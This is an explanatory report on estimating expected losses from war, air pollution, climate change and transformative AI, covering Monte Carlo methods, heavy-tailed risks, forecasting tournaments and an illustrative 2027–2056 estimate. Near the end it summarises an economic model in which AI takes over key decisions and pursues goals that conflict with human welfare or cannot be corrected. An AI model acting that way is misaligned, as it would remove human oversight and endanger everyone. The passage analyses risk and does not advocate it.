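Whether separate estimates can be added therefore depends on their baseline. The same equations give a different result if each loss comes from a model in which the other problem doesn't exist. When γ is 2, such losses add exactly, so two losses of 30% make 60%. When γ is 3, the combined loss is larger than the sum, and two losses of 10% make about 21%.

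| How each loss was measured, with γ at 2 | Two losses of 10% | Two losses of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| With the other threat present | 18% | 46% |
| As certain cuts, one after the other | 19% | 51% |
| In a world without the other threat | 20% | 60% |

Climate models such as DICE don't include wars, so their estimates belong in the bottom row. The choice hardly matters when losses are a few per cent, but some transformative scenarios produce losses of 20% or more, and then it can change the total by more than resolving many of the disputes about the evidence would.

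The same arithmetic affects decisions about which catastrophes to prevent. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing either of two catastrophes is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each looks worthwhile. But after society has paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what remains, less than it costs, so society should prevent only one. In their illustration with seven catastrophes, it is best to prevent all except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe when γ is 2. When γ is 4, preventing the climate catastrophe also becomes worthwhile. Martin and Pindyck call these inputs speculative, so the example shows how sensitive such choices are to the inputs but doesn't justify neglecting the climate.

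Martin and Pindyck later extended the model to catastrophes that kill people. If a life is worth seven times lifetime consumption and γ is 2, one death reduces welfare as much as an 88% cut in that person's consumption would. They applied this to pandemics and economic collapses. With γ at 3 and their more cautious figures for the risks, preventing pandemics is worth about 10% of consumption and preventing collapses about 23%. About 40% of the value of preventing pandemics comes from the background threat of collapses. They also prove that preventing both is worth more than preventing the larger threat alone, but less than w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂, or 31% here, where w₁ and w₂ are the values of preventing each threat alone.

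This extension suits fast-growing economies less well, because the money value of a life then rises only in line with consumption. It is safer to calculate everyone's utility in each simulated future, counting deaths and lost income together, and convert the total into a percentage of consumption only at the end. Deaths and DALYs can still be added directly once duplicates are removed.

### When one cause drives both losses

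A race between states to develop AI could raise both losses. It would give rivals more reason to attack each other and make them reluctant to accept a carbon tax that slowed their data centres. In Ye and colleagues' strong case, the climate loss is about 1% of consumption with the best carbon tax and about 23% with weak policy. Fast growth without a race might instead increase pollution but reduce the danger of war, if states could monitor each other better.

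Such links change the result even when the average loss from each problem stays the same. Suppose that γ is 2, and that war and environmental damage each have a one in five chance of cutting consumption by 30% and otherwise cut it by 2%. If the two are independent, there is a 4% chance that both turn out badly, and the combined risk is equivalent to a certain loss of 17.7%. If a race causes both bad outcomes, that chance rises to 20% and the equivalent loss to 19.4%.

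An estimate therefore needs scenarios that set growth, rivalry, climate policy and the danger of war together. At least four would be needed, covering ordinary and fast growth, each with and without a race between rivals. Martin and Pindyck's basic model assumes that catastrophes are independent, but they show that threats one policy would prevent together can be treated as a single kind of event with several possible outcomes. An agreement to end a race could be such a policy, since it might prevent both a war and a surge in emissions.

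*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, attempts to model linked risks. It describes five scenarios for the world up to 2075: runaway AI, climate cataclysm, world war, escaped synthetic organisms, and a boom that ends in collapse. It translates them into curves for 19 indicators, such as GDP and trade, and then combines the shocks. In the model, the world economy recovers within 25 years of a single catastrophe, but not if several strike close together near the middle of the period. With a "modest" added interaction between shocks, three to five catastrophes put humanity on a path towards extinction through economic decline alone.

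The stories are a useful list of links to study, but the numbers are assumptions. The model defines a high impact as a 50% change in an indicator's growth rate, and most of its shocks slow growth without reversing it. If growth fell from 3% to 1.5% a year for 25 years, the economy would end up 31% smaller than it would have been but still 45% larger than at the start, which is a serious loss but far from extinction. The extreme result depends on the interaction effect, which is an assumption rather than an estimate from past disasters. The paper acknowledges that the model leaves out deaths, and a fall in GDP doesn't measure how many people survive.

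Researchers have measured a few of the links that a better model would need. Petrova and colleagues simulated how war and poverty reinforce each other, and the studies of heat and conflict give a range for another link. There is no comparable measurement of how an AI race affects climate policy, so anyone building a joint scenario has to state that link as an assumption and show how much the total changes without it.

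## How should uncertainty be carried through the estimate?

Every factor in the accounting formula is uncertain, but for different reasons, and the reason determines whether an analyst should average over the possibilities.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Even someone who knew the exact rate of war couldn't say whether one on the scale of the Second World War will begin within 30 years | Average, and give the probability as well |
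| Unknown parameter | The exponent for the sizes of wars, α, could be 1.46 or 1.60 | Average |
| Unknown model | Warming of 3°C could cost 3.1% of output, as in DICE, or 53%, as Bilal and Känzig project | Show each result, then a weighted average |
| Disputed value | Pure time preference could be zero or 1% | Show separately |

An expected loss is an average over possible outcomes, so it is correct to average over chance and unknown parameters. Averaging over models is also legitimate, but the weights are a matter of judgement, and readers who would choose other weights need each model's results separately.

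Uncertainty about values is different because the average of two ethical views may be a view nobody holds. Suppose one person gives a death in 100 years the same weight as a death today, while another discounts it at 4% a year and so gives it a weight of 0.02. The average weight is 0.51, and 98% of it comes from the first person. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) reports the same effect across whole populations. In one case, where warming helps at first and harms later, averaging over people's different preferences gives a social cost of carbon 195 times as high as using the average preference.

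### Monte Carlo simulation

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the expected number of indirect deaths per year from one kind of very large war. The three inputs below are invented, and each has a 90% range from a tenth of its median to ten times its median.

| Input | Median | 90% range |
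|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that the war begins | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Direct deaths | 10 million | 1 million to 100 million |
| Indirect deaths per direct death | 2 | 0.2 to 20 |

1. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution. Here all three are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve.
2. The computer draws one value for each input, such as a chance of 1 in 3,000, 40 million direct deaths and a ratio of 0.5.
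3. It multiplies them, which gives about 6,700 deaths a year, and stores the result.
4. It repeats the second and third steps many thousands of times.
5. It averages the results to obtain the expected loss and sorts them to find the median and the 90% range.

This example is simple enough to solve without a computer. In a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation of each logarithm is

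**σ = ln(10)/1.645 = 1.40**

The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which is 2.66 here. When the three inputs are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, so the mean is 2.66³, or about 19, times the median. Multiplying the three medians gives 2,000 deaths a year, while the expected number is about 38,000.

Multiplying best guesses understates the expected loss if those guesses are medians, as they often are, because high values raise the average far more than low values reduce it. If an input is ten times its median, the product rises by 900%, but if it is a tenth of its median, the product falls by only 90%.

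Multiplying means avoids this error, at least for independent inputs, but it hides the shape of the distribution. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, give an example from the search for alien civilisations. They multiply nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance that intelligent life arises around a star. Using 0.1 for each gives one chance in a billion, or an average of 100 inhabited stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. That average is correct, but it makes an empty galaxy seem practically impossible. When the nine factors vary across their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

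Correlation between inputs can matter more than their ranges. In a world with deadlier weapons, a war between great powers might be both more likely and more damaging to the food supply. The correlation in the table is between the logarithms of each pair of inputs. The last column caps deaths at 8 billion in each run.

| Correlation | 90% range of the product | Mean divided by median | The same, with the cap |
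|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 17 times either side | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 54 times either side | 19 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 280 times either side | 357 | 131 |
| 1 | 1,000 times either side | 6,800 | 380 |

An analyst who omits correlations between factors assumes they are zero. If the factors are positively correlated, multiplying their means underestimates the expected loss.

A simulation also needs enough runs. With independent inputs and no cap, the top 1% of runs account for 54% of the mean, so an estimate from 1,000 runs depends mostly on ten of them. The standard error of that estimate is about 60% of the true mean, compared with 6% for 100,000 runs.

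Running a simulation more times can't correct a bad model. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, points out that simulations of climate and the economy usually vary the parameters but treat the form of each equation as certain. The probability distributions for those parameters are also assumptions, because the modeler has to guess each one's range and shape instead of a single value.

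### The dismal theorem

For some distributions the average is infinite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that, under certain assumptions, people today should be willing to give up almost anything for one more unit of consumption in a future that might include a catastrophe. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and Y its logarithm. With the standard utility function, an extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), so its expected value today is

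**E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]**

where β is the discount for pure time preference. If Y follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation s, this equals β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.

When s is unknown and must be estimated from a limited number of observations, allowing for every value it might have turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has a heavier tail. With ten degrees of freedom, roughly what ten observations provide, the chance of a result six standard deviations below average is about 1 in 15,000, compared with 1 in a billion under the bell curve. As consumption falls towards zero, its probability now shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra unit grows, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite for any finite number of them.

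The theorem assumes that nothing known in advance puts a firm limit on s, that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and that an extra unit of consumption then becomes arbitrarily valuable.

Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything on climate policy. To make the answer finite, the paper sets a floor under consumption, D, which depends on how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophic end:

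**D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))**

Here λ is like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, measured in multiples of consumption. With η at 2, a λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption, where an extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is today. A λ of 1,000 puts the floor at about 0.1%, where an extra unit is worth about a million times as much. The estimate is no longer infinite, but it depends on λ, which nobody can measure. Weitzman also warns that a simulation has to include losses of up to 99% of consumption to be credible.

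Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the real tail is heavy enough for the theorem to hold. In a simplified version where the chance of very low consumption follows a power law with exponent k, the theorem holds only if η is greater than about 1 + k. Nordhaus measured falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, many of them caused by war. Estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the sample. If k is 3, η would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people's usual aversion to risk.

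This reply is less secure at the lower end of the range for k. If k is 2.3, the threshold is 3.3, which is inside the range of 2 to 5 that Martin and Pindyck report for η. A country in collapse can also trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which wouldn't be possible if the whole world collapsed. Nordhaus's objection to the assumption about utility is better. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it hits, and no society behaves like that.

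Pindyck removes the infinity by assuming that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising at some point. In the example, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, and η is 2. Two distributions each give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C, but the chance of warming above 10°C is 0.7% in the thin-tailed one and 4% in the heavy-tailed one. The table gives the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, relative to a value of 1 with no warming.

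| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low limit on losses, climate policy is more valuable under the thin-tailed distribution than under the heavy-tailed one, because the thin-tailed distribution gives moderately high temperatures a larger probability. Whether a heavy tail justifies stricter policy therefore depends on how bad the worst outcomes can get.

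Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for an infinite average social cost of carbon in 100,000 runs of each of three integrated assessment models. DICE and PAGE showed finite averages, while FUND's results fitted the dismal theorem when the discount rate was low. The PAGE result is weak evidence about the world because its modellers gave each uncertain input a fixed minimum and maximum.

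The population limits the number of deaths, as in the capped power law of war sizes. Bounding welfare likewise limits the loss from lower consumption. If death is the worst outcome and has a utility of zero, nobody can lose more than the whole value of their life. The expected loss is then finite, but rare events can still account for most of it. A 0.1% chance that everyone dies adds 8 million expected deaths, more than organised violence would cause in 30 years at the 2025 rate. If the estimate also counts people who would never be born, the limit depends on how many future generations it includes.

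Nordhaus suggests checking an estimate by repeating the calculation with rarer and rarer events. A planner deciding how far from a fault to build might consider earthquakes with a yearly chance of 1 in 100, then 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10,000. If the recommended distance stops changing much, the planner can stop. If it keeps growing, the answer is determined by the rarest event the planner chose to include, and the report should give results for several such cutoffs.

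### What forecasters can add

The 2022 nuclear forecasts mentioned earlier came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest exercise of its kind, with 169 participants, about half specialists and half superforecasters. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. The organisers next merged each superforecaster team with a specialist team, and finally showed everyone the arguments of other teams. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage. Because nobody could be rewarded for correctly forecasting extinction, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts on short-term questions and accurate predictions of other participants' answers.

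| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Engineered disease that kills over 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. They think some participants were looking for arguments to confirm what they already believed.

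The experts may not be typical of their fields. Readers discussing the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to the subject. In a public survey the readers also cited, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds rather than percentages. The answer format probably affects specialists less, but nobody has shown how much less.

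The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions by 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

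The four results were not independent, because faster progress in AI makes each one more likely. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of seeing all four. The forecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, and correlated inputs in a simulation likewise tend to be wrong together. Both groups erred in the other direction on clean technology, expecting machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the real figure was 0.01 million.

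These errors are a good reason not to use the 2022 forecasts of a transformative technology's arrival unchanged. They are less informative about the dangers, because people who forecast short-term questions well were no more or less worried about the long term than the others. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

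The wording of forecasting questions limits what an analyst can do with the answers. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues against yes-or-no forecasts of a "disaster", because a heavy-tailed harm has no typical size. Two forecasters could agree on a 2% chance of a war that kills at least 800 million people, while one expects such a war to kill 1 billion and the other 4 billion. Their expected death tolls would be 20 million and 80 million.

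### Combining forecasts that differ tenfold

Suppose one group puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 10%. The ordinary average is 5.05%, while the geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 1%. Which to use depends on why the groups disagree. If they hold different theories of the world and either might be right, the expected loss should be calculated from the ordinary average, weighted by how credible each theory is. Even a 10% weight on the higher forecast gives about 1.1%, eleven times the lower forecast. If both groups are making noisy guesses from the same evidence, with errors that multiply, the geometric mean is a better central estimate. But it is a median, so the expected probability is somewhat higher.

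*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* breaks the risk from power-seeking AI into a chain of steps, collects reviewers' probabilities for each, and fits a distribution to them so that the result shows how much the reviewers disagree. The median reviewer's figures imply a 9% risk of catastrophe, but about a tenth of the fitted distribution lies above 17%. Users of the model can also set their own weights for each expert and for rival ways of judging the risk.

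Another option is to give separate results and find the point at which the conclusion would change. Clancy does this in a study of whether faster science is worth the danger of engineered diseases. The experts' forecasts imply yearly deaths 20 times as high as the superforecasters' do, and a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high. Leaving extinction aside, Clancy calculates that the benefits of science outweigh the harm unless new dangers raise yearly mortality by more than about 0.15% of the population, or 12 million deaths a year at today's population. Both groups' forecasts are well below that, so their disagreement affects the conclusion only when extinction is included. In one version of the model, the experts' figures imply that faster science is harmful if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare.

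It also helps to find out what the disagreement is about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 who were worried about it, to look for why they disagreed. If two groups differ mainly over one intermediate event, such as whether governments would halt a dangerous project, a model can treat that event as a separate input.

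### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Analysts who distrust every available probability can still compare policies by using robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation. The goal is to find a policy that does acceptably well across many futures. Analysts test each policy under a wide range of assumptions, identify the conditions in which it fails badly, improve it and test it again.

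One way to compare the policies is by regret, meaning how much worse a policy turns out in a given future than the best policy for that future. The invented losses below are percentages of consumption and include the cost of each policy.

| Policy | Ordinary growth | Fast growth | Fast growth with an AI race | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 4 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Carbon tax | 3 | 5 | 22 | 10 |
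| Carbon tax and arms control | 5 | 6 | 12 | 2 |

The third policy is best in only one of the three futures but never does much worse than the alternatives. The carbon tax alone has the lower expected loss only if the chance of a race is below 9% to 17%, depending on how likely the other two futures are. People who can't agree on a probability can often agree on whether it is above or below such a threshold.

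The method still requires some judgement, because someone has to decide which futures to include. Adding a far-fetched future in which arms control leads to disaster could reverse the ranking.

Sensitivity tests show which input causes most of the spread. When independent lognormal inputs are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add, so each input's share of the total is easy to calculate. If three inputs have 90% ranges that extend a factor of 2, 3 and 10 either side of their medians, their shares are 7%, 17% and 76%. The 90% range of the result extends a factor of 14 either side of its median. Knowing the first input exactly would reduce that factor only to 13, while knowing the third exactly would reduce it to less than 4.

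In more complicated models, an analyst can fix one input, rerun the simulation and measure how far the variance falls, then repeat this for many values of that input and average the results. Changing one input while holding the others at their best guesses is quicker, but it misses how inputs interact. For example, arms control might matter little in a peaceful world but a great deal during a race.

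### What a published range leaves out

A published range covers only the inputs that its authors varied. Rennert and colleagues put the social cost of carbon at $44 to $413 a tonne, and Bilal and Känzig put it at $399 to $2,015. Each range mainly describes the uncertainty within one method. The two hardly overlap, so at least one is much too narrow as a measure of the total uncertainty.

The first thing to check is which inputs stayed fixed. Ye and colleagues' simulations of DICE-AI vary only three parameters, although replacing the damage function raised one of their estimated losses almost tenfold. Changes of method can also move an estimate further than its margin of error suggests. For example, Federle and colleagues' figure for output lost in war fell from 30% to almost 10% between drafts.

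A reader can roughly correct for an input whose uncertainty a study leaves out. Suppose the study reports a range of a factor of 2 either side of its median, but holds fixed an independent input that is uncertain by a factor of 5. The combined range is a factor of e^√(ln²2 + ln²5), or almost 6, either side of the median.

### A standard for reporting results

A report of expected losses should give at least the following:

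- the baseline, the period, the people counted and the unit of loss
- the mean, the median and the 90% range, with the share of the mean that comes from the worst 1% of runs
- separate results for each scenario, each rival model and each disputed value, with any weights used to combine them
- the largest war and the worst fall in consumption that the model allows, and the result when those limits change
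- the source of every input, marked as measured, modelled or judged, with the assumed correlations and a list of the inputs held fixed
- the input that contributes most to the spread, and the value at which the main conclusion would reverse
- the number of runs, and whether the mean was still changing when they ended.

For the invented war at the start of this section, a short version would read: "Our mean estimate is 35,000 more indirect deaths a year than in a world without this kind of war. The median is 2,000 and the 90% range is 37 to 108,000. About half of the mean comes from the worst 1% of runs. We assume that the three inputs are independent and that no war kills more than 8 billion people. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of inputs, the mean would be about 260,000."

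## What does a complete estimate look like?

The illustrative estimate below covers 2027 to 2056 and has four rows: continuing conflict, a very large war, air pollution and climate change. The baseline is a world without any of these harms, so the first result is their whole burden. A year of life counts equally everywhere and is not discounted, and people who are never born don't count. The population averages 9 billion, which makes 270 billion person-years.

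### Four rows under ordinary growth

Organised violence killed 187,000 people in 2024 and 244,600 in 2025, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). If the average of the two years persisted, violence would directly kill 6.5 million people by 2056. Adding two indirect deaths for each direct one brings the total to 19 million. The estimate ranges from 7 million, using the 2024 toll and Gaza's ratio of 0.2 indirect deaths per direct death, to 38 million, using Rustad's count of 255,000 for 2025 and a ratio of four.

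We define a very large war as one with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Clauset's figures imply a 16% chance of one in 30 years. If no war can exceed 100 million battle deaths, such wars average 40.4 million under the power law. At the Second World War's ratio of 4.4 total deaths per battle death, that is 178 million deaths, so the expected toll is 0.16 × 178 = 28 million. The 2022 nuclear forecasts imply a similar toll of at least 15 to 27 million. Raising the cap to 1.8 billion battle deaths raises the expected toll to 116 million. The lowest estimate, 1.4 million, combines the superforecasters' 1.4% chance of a nuclear war with an assumed toll of 100 million deaths.

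The two war rows overlap little, because no war on the scale of the second happened in 2024 or 2025. They also leave no large gap. The power law gives about 85,000 battle deaths a year for smaller wars between states, and the first row already includes about that many from the war between Russia and Ukraine.

In 2023, people lost 29 years of healthy life to air pollution for every death it caused, including years of illness. If deaths stay at 7.9 million a year, as earlier trends suggest, they will total 237 million by 2056 (192 to 282 million). Deaths show little sign of falling so far. Only 14% of monitored cities met the World Health Organization's guideline for fine particles in 2025, down from 17% of a slightly smaller sample the year before, according to Business Standard's *Global air quality worsens in 2025 as most cities miss WHO standards* (2026).

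For climate change, Bressler's path implies about 6 million deaths from heat by 2056, but lost output accounts for more of the welfare loss. As the world warms from about 1.4°C to 2.3°C, the DICE damage function gives an average output loss of 1.2%, while Bilal and Känzig's results imply about 25%. The estimate uses a weight of 90% for DICE and 10% for Bilal and Känzig.

To convert deaths to life-years, we assume that each war death takes away 40 years of life and each heat death 15, because heat mostly kills old people. We express the loss as an equivalent cut in consumption that lasts for the 30 years, not permanently. With γ at 1 and growth of 2% a year, a year of life is worth 6.3 units of utility on average. Air pollution takes away 7.0 billion life-years over 270 billion person-years, so the loss is 7.0 × 6.3 / 270 = 0.16 units of utility per person per year. A 15% cut in consumption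 does the same harm, since −ln(1 − 0.15) = 0.16.

| Ordinary growth, 2027–2056 | Expected deaths | Range | Life-years lost | Consumption-equivalent loss | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing conflict | 19 million | 7 to 38 million | 0.8 billion | 1.8% | 0.6% to 3.5% |
| Very large war | 28 million | 1.4 to 116 million | 1.1 billion | 2.6% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Air pollution | 237 million | 192 to 282 million | 7.0 billion | 15% | 12% to 18% |
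| Climate change | 6 million | 0 to 10 million | 0.1 billion | 4.1% | 1.2% to 25% |
| All four | 290 million | – | 9.0 billion | 22% | – |

The last line is slightly less than the sum of the percentages because it is calculated from the combined loss of utility. It is also an average that few possible futures resemble, since the second row will most likely be zero.

The war rows omit lost output, which would raise them by perhaps 15%, and military spending, which is another 2.5% of world GDP. The 2056 cutoff lowers the climate change estimate most, because on Bressler's path about 75 million more people die from heat between 2057 and 2100.

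### The same rows under fast growth

In the transformative scenario, income per person grows by 10% a year. The other changes are judgements, chosen to fall within the ranges in earlier sections:

- Indirect deaths in continuing conflicts fall from two per direct death to one, because poor countries can afford more food and medical care. The number of direct deaths stays the same.
- The hazard rate for a very large war rises by half. A multiplier of 1.5 is the geometric mean of the hopeful 0.45 and the pessimistic 5.1, and it raises the 30-year chance from 16% to 23%.
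- A very large war kills twice as many people, or 356 million on average.
- Deaths from household smoke fall steadily from 2.8 million a year to zero by 2056 as families buy clean stoves. Deaths from outdoor pollution stay level, because cleaner technology only offsets the growth of industry.
- The world emits an extra 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which adds about 0.3°C by 2056.

| | Deaths, ordinary | Deaths, transformative | Life-years, ordinary | Life-years, transformative | Consumption-equivalent loss, transformative |
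|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing conflict | 19 million | 13 million | 0.8 billion | 0.5 billion | 1.4% |
| Very large war | 28 million | 82 million | 1.1 billion | 3.3 billion | 8.7% |
| Air pollution | 237 million | 195 million | 7.0 billion | 5.7 billion | 15% |
| Climate change | 6 million | 6 million | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion | 4.6% |
| All four | 290 million | 296 million | 9.0 billion | 9.6 billion | 27% |

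The technology barely changes the total number of deaths, but war replaces air pollution as the cause of many of them. It still adds 0.6 billion lost life-years, because people killed in war lose more years of life than people killed by pollution. The last column is a share of consumption, which is much larger with the technology, so when comparing 27% here with 22% in the ordinary case, each percentage point represents more goods here.

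Climate change looks milder here than in DICE-AI, where Ye and colleagues find that climate costs cancel about 27% of AI's gains in their strong case with weak policy, and 1% with the best carbon tax. They use an infinite time horizon, and most of the damage comes after 2056.

### What would change the ranking?

Air pollution ranks first in the ordinary case over most of the ranges. Climate change overtakes it only if Bilal and Känzig's result gets a weight above about 54%. A very large war would have to kill 1.1 billion people on average to overtake it, which is more than the power law gives even with the cap at 1.8 billion battle deaths. The two war rows change places more easily. If the chance of a very large war is below 11%, continuing conflict causes more expected deaths.

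The value placed on a life also matters. Clancy, whose study of faster science appeared in the last section, values a year of life at 2 units of utility instead of 6. That lowers the loss from air pollution from 15% to about 6%, and a weight of only 17% on Bilal and Känzig's estimate is then enough to rank climate change first.

In the transformative case, war can become the largest source of loss if very large wars become four times as deadly instead of twice as deadly. Raising γ shrinks the loss from climate change, which is mainly lost output, relative to the loss from air pollution. The loss from air pollution is about three times the loss from climate change when γ is 1, and about five times when γ is 1.5.

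### What would reverse the technology's effect?

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the transformative case.

| Changed assumption | Life-years lost compared with ordinary growth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 billion more |
| The chance of a very large war stays at 16% | 0.4 billion fewer |
| Very large wars become no deadlier | 1.0 billion fewer |
| Deaths from outdoor particles fall steadily to half by 2056 | 0.4 billion fewer |
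| Deaths from household smoke don't fall | 1.9 billion more |
| Very large wars become four times as deadly | 3.9 billion more |

The estimate changes sign when the hazard multiplier passes about 1.17. Research on war is not precise enough to distinguish a multiplier of 1.1 from one of 1.3, so the estimate gives no reason to believe that the technology would do more harm than good, or the reverse.

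If arms control kept the chance of a very large war at 16% and clean-air rules halved deaths from outdoor particles by 2056, the transformative world would lose 7.5 billion life-years instead of 9.6 billion. The avoidable loss of 2.1 billion life-years is more than three times the technology effect. Most of the saving comes from reductions in air pollution and war that governments could pursue in either scenario.

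None of these figures includes what people gain from being richer. If growth reached everyone equally, the extra consumption by 2056 would be worth as much as 42 billion life-years with γ at 1, or 17 billion with γ at 2. Both are far larger than the 0.6 billion lost. The technology would have to bring a danger much greater than those in the four rows to outweigh the growth. Economists have begun to model that trade-off.

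### How much would people pay to reduce a deadly risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks how much of its income a society should spend to make it safer. There is a single danger of extinction, which arrives after some years, and spending before then reduces it. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

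**s/(1 − s) = e × δ × V**

Here δ is the risk, e is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a year of consumption at $56,000, V is about 180. With δ at 1% and e at a cautious 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

The full model gives much higher spending. Its main case assumes a 1% risk from a danger that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger arrives, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% a year. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the main case's spending from 15.8% to 29.5%.

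The best amount to spend on reducing the risk is sometimes zero. In the main case, people would pay 60% of a year's GDP to remove all the risk that can be removed. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that risk. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 and by ten years gives 3, and any result above 1 justifies some spending. If the risk were 0.1%, the result would be 0.3, so no spending would be justified. Jones also drew the inputs at random 10 million times. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% in 65% of them.

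The value of life in this model has a fairly firm basis in American policy. But nobody has measured how much safer a billion dollars makes AI, so the simulation draws the effectiveness of spending from a wide range in which every value is equally likely.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Growiec and Prettner ask a different question, which is how large a risk of extinction a planner would accept in return for faster growth. They split the danger into four steps: transformative AI arrives, it takes over the main decisions, its goals conflict with human welfare, or its goals fit at first but later go wrong and nobody can correct them. With the probabilities written p₁ to p₄,

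**P(extinction) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄**

If each is one half, the result is 19%. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict the true figure because there are no precedents. They compare annual growth of 1.75% without a takeover to growth of up to 40% after one. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% if γ is 1, but only up to 0.28% if γ is 1.5. If γ is 1, the planner would also permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk.

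Much of the gap between 45% and 0.28% comes from the starting level of consumption, which affects how much a year of life is worth. The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and its results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1, a year of life is then worth about 11 years' consumption. With γ at 1.5, it is worth about 430, because people are already so far above the minimum that extra goods add almost nothing to their welfare. If a year of life were worth six years' consumption today, as in Jones's earlier calibration, and nothing else changed, the acceptable risk with γ at 1.5 would be about 16%. The finding that a cautious planner would accept almost no risk therefore depends on the value of life at least as much as on caution.

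Clancy studies ordinary scientific progress and compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause delays both the benefits of science and the date at which small groups can engineer deadly diseases. In a simplified version, a parent cares about a child and a grandchild. Another year of science exposes both to an extra yearly risk of death, d, for one year. It raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125% through income and 0.261% through health. The two sides balance when

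**2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d = 0.19%**

In Clancy's preferred version, the break-even threshold is about 0.12%. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply much smaller increases, of 0.0021% for superforecasters and 0.0385% for experts. In the illustrative estimate, the technology adds 54 million expected deaths from very large wars, or 0.02% of the population a year, which is well below Clancy's threshold. With the pessimistic multiplier of 5.1 and wars four times as deadly, the figure rises to 0.14%, slightly above the threshold.

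| Model | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Clancy | 2 | A year of science is worth having if it adds less than 0.12% to yearly mortality |
| Jones | 4.5 | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year against a 1% extinction risk |
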